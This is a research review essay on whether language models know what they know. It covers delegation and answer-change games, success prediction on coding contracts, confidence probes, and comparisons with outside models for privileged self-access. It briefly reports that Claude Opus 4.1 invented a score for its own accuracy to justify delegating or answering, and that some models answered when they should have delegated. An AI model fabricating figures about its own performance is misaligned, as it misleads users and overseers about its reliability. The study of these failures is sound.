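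Models sometimes change their answers merely because the prompt has changed. Ackerman measured this with a neutral prompt, which says that the earlier response was "lost in transmission" and asks the model to choose again. The score is

(change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate).

If a model changes 20 per cent of its answers after the neutral prompt and 60 per cent in the game, it scores 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

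A model could also change its answers without anticipating them. Ackerman tested three such strategies on multiple-choice questions:

| Strategy | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Choose at random | Chance accuracy on questions the model originally got wrong |
| Choose an implausible option | No preference for the option the model originally ranked second |
| Make the choice noisier | Higher answer entropy than in the baseline test |

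GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more often than they did after the neutral prompt, on both science and factual questions, and none of the three strategies fitted their results. When GPT-4.1 changed its answer in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier interim report, it switched to its original second choice 57 per cent of the time on science questions and 71 per cent on factual ones. Choosing at random among the three remaining options would give 33 per cent. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 also favoured their second choices, but their answers had higher entropy than in the baseline test, so added noise could explain part of their success.

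The results for the three OpenAI models are good evidence that a model can use its preferred answer to select a different one. They don't show that the model represents the preferred answer as its own belief, because the instruction to choose differently might just suppress whichever option is currently strongest. Models also changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain in the baseline test, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate self-prediction because a confident answer should be the easiest to predict and avoid.

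Ackerman acknowledges that neither game can exclude every surface cue, and that developers may have trained some models to know which kinds of question they are bad at. Such training is unlikely to explain all the results, because models from several companies succeeded, including on obscure facts. A later conference poster, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026), repeats the main findings and both limits without adding newer models. Comparable tests on people and a search for the internal signal remained future work.

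### Predicting success and choosing tasks

The same approach can test whether models take on work they can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident on average, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Larger and newer models were not generally better at this, but newer and more capable Claude models were less overconfident and apparently better at telling the two apart.

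The researchers then offered the models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model earned one dollar for each success and lost one dollar for each failure. As with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, accepting a contract is profitable on average only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent. Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them. Accepting all of them or none would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract.

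After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It had become more selective, which let it use its existing ability to tell feasible tasks from impossible ones, but that ability had not improved. For example, a model that accepts half the contracts and succeeds at 65 per cent of those earns an average of 15 cents per contract offered.

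Barkan and colleagues found that all the models chose approximately rationally given their own estimates of success, and made poor choices mainly because those estimates were too high. This is a fairly lenient test of rationality, because the researchers inferred each model's attitude to risk from its choices. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell much more than its predicted success rate, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion. The difference could also mean that its stated estimates lagged behind the information that guided its decisions.

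Models often did not get better at predicting their own success as they worked through a long task. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models software problems that allowed up to 70 tool calls each, and asked them after every call to predict whether they would succeed. Only four of the models predicted success significantly better after submitting a solution than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. This matters for AI agents because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes, they have to judge when to verify something and when a task is finished.

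The survey by Liu and colleagues reaches a less favourable conclusion about control. In several studies it covers, models had information that predicted their performance but did not reliably use it to change strategy. In another, models could not work out how to divide limited effort among several problems or when to give up on one. Accepting or declining a contract is a simpler decision, with the reward and penalty stated in the prompt, which may explain why models handled it better.

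### Confidence as a sign of commitment

As mentioned earlier, Kumaran found that verbal confidence generally predicted whether a model would later give or withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The size of this difference is the decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for the decision to give an answer − AUROC for correctness.

The models rated their confidence before being told that they could withhold the answer. Across eight models and several sets of questions, prompts and rating formats, the average gap was 0.16 for verbal confidence and close to zero for token probability. The gap was about as large in models that reasoned in writing as in those that did not.

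Even if confidence predicts a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness, it may still be only an estimate of correctness. For example, a model might estimate imperfectly whether it is right and decline to answer whenever that estimate falls below 50 per cent. The estimate would then predict every decision to answer or decline, but it would sometimes be wrong about correctness.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that token probability could predict, in the four models that did not write out their reasoning. When these models rated their confidence with phrases, the remainder still predicted their decisions, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence partly expresses a readiness to commit to an answer. Activations in Gemma 4 31B fit this account. A probe at the token after the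 answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, and correctness with one of 0.66. Steering those activations towards higher or lower verbal confidence also changed how often the model declined.

A less radical reading is that the model consistently misjudges certain questions. It would then give each of them the wrong confidence rating and base its decision on the same mistake. The remainder would still predict the decision and not the truth, even though the model was trying to estimate correctness. On either reading, users should not take a firm answer as strong evidence that it is right.

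In every combination of model and question set, the models declined more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, but the difference was only 3 to 26 percentage points.

### Poor self-knowledge or reluctance to delegate?

As with GPT-5's many wrong answers on Artificial Analysis' test, a poor result in an opt-out test could come from an inability to identify errors or from a habit of answering anyway. The two can produce almost the same score. Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 out of 100 questions:

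| | Model that dislikes delegating | Model with poor self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, would be right | 50 | 33 |
| Answers, would be wrong | 40 | 17 |
| Delegates, would be right | 0 | 17 |
| Delegates, would be wrong | 10 | 33 |
| Correlation between answering and being right | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The model that dislikes delegating identifies its errors perfectly but acts on only a fifth of them. The other delegates the right number of questions but often picks the wrong ones. A low correlation like those in the Delegate Game could come from either, so Ackerman also measured whether models delegated too much or too little:

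bias = *F* × *t* − *M* × (1 − *t*).

Here *F* is the rate at which a model answers questions it got wrong in the baseline test, *M* is the rate at which it delegates questions it got right, and *t* is the teammate's accuracy. A positive value means the model answers too often. With a teammate who is right 70 per cent of the time, the model that avoids delegating has a bias of 0.8 × 0.7 − 0 × 0.3, or 0.56. The model with poor self-knowledge has a bias of 0.34 × 0.7 − 0.34 × 0.3, or about 0.14. The measure is imperfect because poor calibration can also raise it, as it does for the second model.

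The clearest evidence of reluctance to delegate comes from games in which the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly. Delegating is then the best choice whether or not a model can answer correctly itself, so poor self-knowledge cannot explain a failure to delegate. Some models still rarely delegated, although nearly all of them delegated more to better teammates, so the teammate's record did affect their choices.

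OpenAI's models were especially inclined to answer. Ackerman tested four of them on four question sets and found a significant bias towards answering in all but one of the 16 cases. Ackerman suggests that this bias comes from post-training and may explain GPT-5's weak results in the Delegate Game. The pattern is consistent with the fact that most tests reward guessing, but models from one company also share much besides their post-training. Grok 3 had the opposite bias and delegated too often.

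A general reluctance to delegate cannot explain all the failures, because it would not make a model delegate more of the numerical questions it is good at. Claude Opus 4.1 had a different problem. The prompt had not told it how many of its own answers were right, so when Ackerman let it explain its choices, it sometimes invented a score (22 per cent in one explanation, 64 per cent in others) and used it to justify delegating or answering.

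## Is it self-evaluation, or recognition of familiar and easy questions?

A language model could judge quite well which questions it can answer and still use no information about itself, as the example of the scientists and politicians showed. Ackerman tried to remove such cues statistically. A more direct test compares the model with an outsider, usually another model, given the same questions and the same record of the first model's results. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict its own right and wrong answers better than the outsider does. Jameson, Nelson and colleagues used the same logic when they compared people's predictions with those of observers.

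*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives an example of why a model's self-reports need to be compared with what an outside reader could guess. One study found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly report its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, which looked like introspection. But when a later study asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, which is the same guess a reader could make from the sentence alone.

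### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared models with outsiders at predicting behaviour rather than knowledge. They asked a model to imagine receiving a prompt, such as the start of a sentence to complete, and to name the second character of the reply it would give. They then sent the prompt separately to see what the model actually wrote. The experiment had three steps:

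1. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour.
2. Fine-tune GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour.
3. Ask both to predict Llama's behaviour on sets of prompts that were absent from the training.

Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent when Llama predicted it. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. Even with more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

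Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, although the new training contained no predictions. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its reply internally and uses that to predict the requested property. This would explain why the models failed when the reply was long, such as when predicting its length or naming a story's main character. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama predicted itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5 per cent accuracy.

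Predicting whether an answer is correct differs from predicting the second character of a reply, because the character depends only on the model, while correctness also depends on the world. A model could simulate its answer perfectly and still not know whether it is right. Kadavath and colleagues provided earlier evidence on knowledge by comparing two models trained on different text. Binder and colleagues describe that evidence as mixed but generally positive, though the differences between the models were small.

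### Self-knowledge or similarity?

A model may predict itself well because no other model is as similar to it. GPT-4o and Llama differ in design, training text and post-training, so GPT-4o is a poor stand-in for Llama even with thousands of examples. To control for this, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) included very similar models, such as models with the same design whose training started from different random numbers.

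Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences in which only one sentence is grammatical. They measured each model's preference by comparing the probabilities it gave the two sentences and by asking it questions such as which was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. One model's answers matched another's probabilities better when the two models were more similar, but the researchers found no further improvement when the answers and probabilities came from the same model. An experiment on predicting the next word led to the same conclusion.

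The models' answers under the two methods often differed. Agreement beyond chance was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Misunderstanding the questions does not by itself explain this, because the models did well on both tasks.

This result does not directly contradict the earlier one, since Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and before fine-tuning Binder's models predicted their own replies about as poorly as if they had always guessed the most common one. But it suggests that the outside models in Binder's study were too different from their targets to settle the question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions, but finds no evidence in these studies that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.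 A model can predict itself well because it is the best available copy of itself, without any separate process of looking inward.

### Can another model predict correctness as well?

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, applied the comparison to knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each model would answer exam questions correctly. In predicting Llama's success, Llama was right 77.6 per cent of the time and Qwen 78.2 per cent. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness, and report similar results for other model families and for models without this training.

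These two percentages are weak evidence, however. Llama answers about 78 per cent of such questions correctly, so a predictor that predicted "right" every time would have done about as well as either model. Two predictors can tie at this level because neither has learned much, even if one had private information it could have used. Comparing AUROC would be more informative.

When the predictors could also see Llama's answer, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did. This is probably because Qwen knows more, since it answers 83.5 per cent of the exam questions correctly. When the answer is visible, the task is partly to check it, and a more knowledgeable model has an advantage even over the model that wrote the answer.

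Xiao and colleagues also trained one eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on the past results of eight different models. Its AUROC was 0.890 for answers from Llama3.1-8B and 0.865 for answers from Gemma3-27B, compared with 0.857 and 0.811 for versions of Qwen3-8B that had each trained on a single model's results. They take this as evidence that confidence estimation is a general skill learned from past results. The gain shows that other models' records are useful, much like the third-person knowledge that Yax and colleagues describe. But it isn't evidence against privileged access, because Qwen3-8B was judging another model's answers in both conditions.

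### How much does the question give away?

Even a weak outside model can be used to predict another model's errors. Seo and colleagues used sBERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The list captures a question's topic and form, but sBERT is too small to store many of the answers. They trained one classifier on these lists to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly, and another on LLaMA's own activations. They used the difference in AUROC between the two classifiers to estimate how much LLaMA's own state contributes to the prediction.

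| Question set | AUROC from sBERT's reading of the question | AUROC from LLaMA's activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, tested on new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA without two-choice questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |

On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, LLaMA was right about most questions on some topics and wrong about most on others, so a classifier could use the domain shortcut and predict from the topic whether LLaMA would be right. When the classifiers were tested on new topics, AUROC fell sharply for both, but the advantage of the one using LLaMA's activations roughly doubled.

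Faulty answer keys can create another shortcut. One dataset lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so it counts "mathematics" as an error although Bernoulli was also a mathematician. If such gaps are more common in some topics, a probe can learn to predict them while appearing to predict the model's errors.

The remaining difference of 0.128 is an imperfect measure of self-knowledge because the subtraction assumes that information from the question and information from the model add up. The subtraction also attributes to the model any information in the question that sBERT did not capture. For example, a small model may lack the information to tell which of two obscure-looking names is famous, while any large model would have it. A larger outside model would therefore be a stricter comparison.

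Seo and colleagues also tried a score that can carry little information about the topic. They told LLaMA to answer in one word and averaged its highest probabilities for the first token. On ParaRel's original split, this score had an AUROC of 0.692, far below the 0.888 for activations. On new topics it reached 0.731, slightly above the activations' 0.703. Because the score did not fall when the topics changed, it is unlikely to depend on recognising them, which is fairly good evidence of a signal specific to the model.

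### Recall without truth

Even a signal from a model's own state may not indicate whether an answer is true. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, rather than Honolulu, because his name and Chicago often appear together in its training text. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that a model produces such an error by the same process as a correct answer, so its activations look much the same in both cases. The paper contrasts this with an invented answer about someone the model knows nothing about, such as "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston.

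To tell the two kinds of error apart, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model from drawing on the person's name and measured how much its predicted probabilities changed. If they changed more for a wrong answer than they did on average for correct answers, the error was called associated, meaning it came from a strong link to the name. Otherwise it was called unassociated. LLaMA-3-8B gave 12,293 answers, of which 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

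They then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers:

| Signal in LLaMA-3-8B | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

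Training the model to decline questions had the same limitation. A version trained to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors declined 82 per cent of new ones, while a version trained on associated errors declined only 33 per cent.

Associated errors are a minority overall, but they are more common for popular subjects, where users might least expect them. For the most popular subjects, 14 per cent of answers were associated errors and 34 per cent were unassociated errors, so nearly three in ten errors came from strong associations. For the least popular subjects, almost every error was unassociated. A probe tested mostly on obscure people could therefore look excellent but miss many of the errors about well-known people.

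This result comes partly from the method. Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors because they depended on the name as strongly as correct answers did, so the two would naturally be hard to tell apart. They acknowledge this for attention, but found the same resemblance when they disrupted other parts of the model. Their broader claim, that activations reflect recall and not truth, is also slightly too strong. The AUROC of 0.69 at the last token is poor but well above the 0.49 for answer probability. Some of that information may concern the type of question, if questions about birthplaces, for example, produce more of these errors than others do. The activations were also recorded before the model answered, and Kumaran and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can detect more errors once it has an answer to check.

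None of this counts against privileged access, because whether a model is recalling something about Brenda Johnston depends on the model, and another model may have read about her. But the finding limits how useful such access is, because a model can correctly detect that it is recalling something and still be wrong.

### How agreement can hide a private signal

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons could have missed privileged access because models tend to get the same questions right. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in turn as the target, with the others as outsiders. For each target, they trained probes to predict from activations at the end of the question whether the target would answer correctly. One probe used the target's own activations, and the others used the outsiders' activations.

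On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its success better than other models' activations did. Gemma's activations were slightly better than the others' at predicting Gemma's success, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' success, so they may contain more information about questions in general.

Any two of the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematics problems. In an invented example, models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and three predictors classify each of A's answers as right or wrong. The first uses only B's results and predicts that A's are the same. The second uses a signal from A's own state that is correct 80 per cent of the time. The third uses only how difficult the question looks.

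| Questions | Number | Correct predictions from B's results | Correct predictions from A's own signal | Correct predictions from difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 50 | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Both models wrong | 30 | 30 | 24 | 25 |
| Only A right | 10 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Only B right | 10 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| All questions | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

All three predictors score 80 out of 100, so the overall score doesn't show that one of them uses private information. On the 20 questions where the models differ, the predictor that uses A's own signal gets 16 right, while the one that uses B's results gets 0 and the one that uses difficulty gets 10.

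Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the probes they had trained on all the questions but scored them only on questions that the target or the outsider, but not both, answered correctly. On three sets of factual questions, the target's own activations now predicted its success better than the outsiders' did, and the difference was statistically significant for every combination of model and question set. On two sets of mathematics problems, the target's activations had no advantage.

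The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and appeared about 10 to 15 layers into the network, which fits evidence that models retrieve facts about a name in their middle layers. For mathematics, Ashuach and colleagues suggest that difficulty depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect. There may also have been little private information to find, because the probes read the activations before the models began writing out their long solutions.

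### How strong is the evidence from disagreement?

The advantage was small. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5 per cent of the distance between the outsider's AUROC and a perfect score. In an analysis that added a larger outsider, Qwen3-32B, the raw differences for the three original models were 0.015 to 0.034 when averaged over layers and 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer. Seven of the nine layer-averaged differences remained significant.

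The scores were also low. On trivia questions, Gemma's advantage of 0.034 was 6.8 per cent of the distance between the outsider's score and a perfect one, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outsider and 0.53 for Gemma's own activations. For the other models and question sets, the same calculation gives an AUROC of roughly 0.50 to 0.58 for a model's own activations. A signal this weak would be of little practical use by itself on these questions, which are among the hardest to predict.

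One objection is that disputed questions are harder, and that this favours a model's own activations for some unrelated reason. Ashuach and colleagues reply that greater difficulty should harm both kinds of probe equally, whereas probes on other models' activations lost more. But the invented table suggests another reason for the larger loss. If a probe on B's activations relies partly on signs that B will succeed, those signs give the wrong prediction about A whenever the models disagree. In the table, predicting from difficulty alone beats predicting from B's results by 10 to 0, although it uses no private information about A.

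This weakens the case that each target has a private signal, but some evidence for model-specific information remains. B's activations can mislead the probe in this way only if they contain something particular to B. Since every model served as both target and outsider, at least some models must have contained information about their own chances of success that the others lacked. To show that the target itself has such information, its own activations should also do clearly better than chance on the disputed questions. At the best layer, the implied AUROCs are about 0.53 to 0.59, so the target's activations probably do beat chance, but not by much.

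A model-specific signal could still be a familiarity cue. Gemma's training data may contain a lot about a minor footballer who hardly appears in Llama's, and Gemma's activations at the end of the question would reflect this even if it had never learned the answer. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained probes on the model's response to those words alone. On the three factual sets, these probes kept 54, 74 and 75 per cent of the original probes' above-chance performance. Much of the overall signal therefore comes from the people and things in a question, regardless of what it asks about them. They did not report this comparison for the disputed questions alone, so it is unclear whether familiarity also explains the private advantage.

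### Explanations and edited prompts

Two 2026 studies looked for privileged access in models' explanations of their own decisions and reached opposite results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Another model then predicted what the first would decide about a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the gain in prediction accuracy from the explanation, as a share of the largest gain possible. If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, and the score is 30 per cent.

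Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same judgement. Models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the family. Most of these models could have drawn on reasoning they had written out before answering, which was private only because nobody else was shown it. Gemma 3 models, which do no such reasoning, had the smallest advantage, 1.7 points. Similarity could again account for the advantage, since a nearly identical model might have written equally useful explanations.

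Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked models to predict how an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. They also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 such predictions about themselves, and trained each on the same amount of data about the other. After training, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

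An earlier study by Belinda Li and others found an advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, predicting whether removing a hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that when the edits are more varied, a model needs much more training before a private signal shows. The outsider could also read the original conversation, which may contain most of the useful evidence.

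Both studies concern what a model will do and why. A model could accurately explain why it made a wrong diagnosis, so neither result would settle whether models can tell which of the things they have learned are true.

### What can each comparison rule out?

If a model judges its own answers better than an outsider does, how informative that result is depends on how well the outsider was chosen. Each kind of comparison rules out some explanations and leaves others.

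| Comparison | What a positive result rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Against a small model that reads the question | Topic and form of the question | Fame of a name, and other facts the small model lacks |
| Against a different large model | Difficulty that most large models can recognise | Greater similarity of the model to itself |
| Against a near twin | Similar design and training text | Chance differences in which names each twin finds familiar |
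| On questions where two models disagree | Success that the models share | Signs of the outsider's own success, which mislead its probe |
| Correct answers against associated errors | Strength of recall alone | Types of question that attract such errors |

A negative result is also limited evidence, because probing or fine-tuning can miss a signal that exists. The probes in these studies were simple, and most of the models had fewer than ten billion parameters.

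None of these studies tested factual knowledge by comparing two nearly identical models, which would be a stronger test than any of the above. Researchers could train two copies of a model on text about the same invented people, with each name appearing equally often for both copies. Each copy would learn the birthplaces of a different half of the people and other facts about the rest. Both copies would then be equally familiar with the names and would answer the same questions. If one copy's activations still predicted that copy's answers better than the other copy's activations did, the advantage would have to come from what it had learned about the birthplaces. Researchers could also give some people false birthplaces, repeated as often as the true ones, to show whether the signal reflects truth or only recall.

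### Are association and self-evaluation rivals?

The "association" that researchers often contrast with real self-evaluation can mean two different things. One is a link between a type of question and success, such as "questions about famous scientists are usually easy". An outsider can learn this link, and a judgement based on it would stay the same if the model forgot everything it knew about a particular scientist. The other is the strength of the link between a name and an answer inside the model. That strength is part of the model's own state, so a judgement that draws on it is self-evaluation in the sense used here, even though training produced both the link and the tendency to rely on it.

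Human judgement is similar in this respect. In Koriat's account, the feeling of knowing depends both on a person's own memory and on the general rule that what comes to mind easily is usually correct.

Self-evaluation may even be less accurate than a shortcut. A model that firmly but wrongly links Anna Keller, a little-known chemist, with Berlin will be confident in its wrong answer if it bases its confidence on its own state. A model that gives low confidence on every question about little-known chemists will be correct to do so here. A test of accuracy alone would score the second model higher, although only the first evaluated its own state.

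Researchers can test whether a model is evaluating its own knowledge or recognising a familiar or easy question by changing what the model has learned, keeping the question the same and seeing whether its confidence changes. To find out how accurate the judgement is, they have to compare it with the correct answers, particularly where recall is strong but the answer is wrong. The best judgement would probably use both the type of question and the strength of the model's recall. A model might learn that its strong recall is reliable for capital cities but less so for the birthplaces of people who became famous somewhere else. An outside observer could learn the rule about birthplaces, but would not know how strongly the model recalls a particular one.
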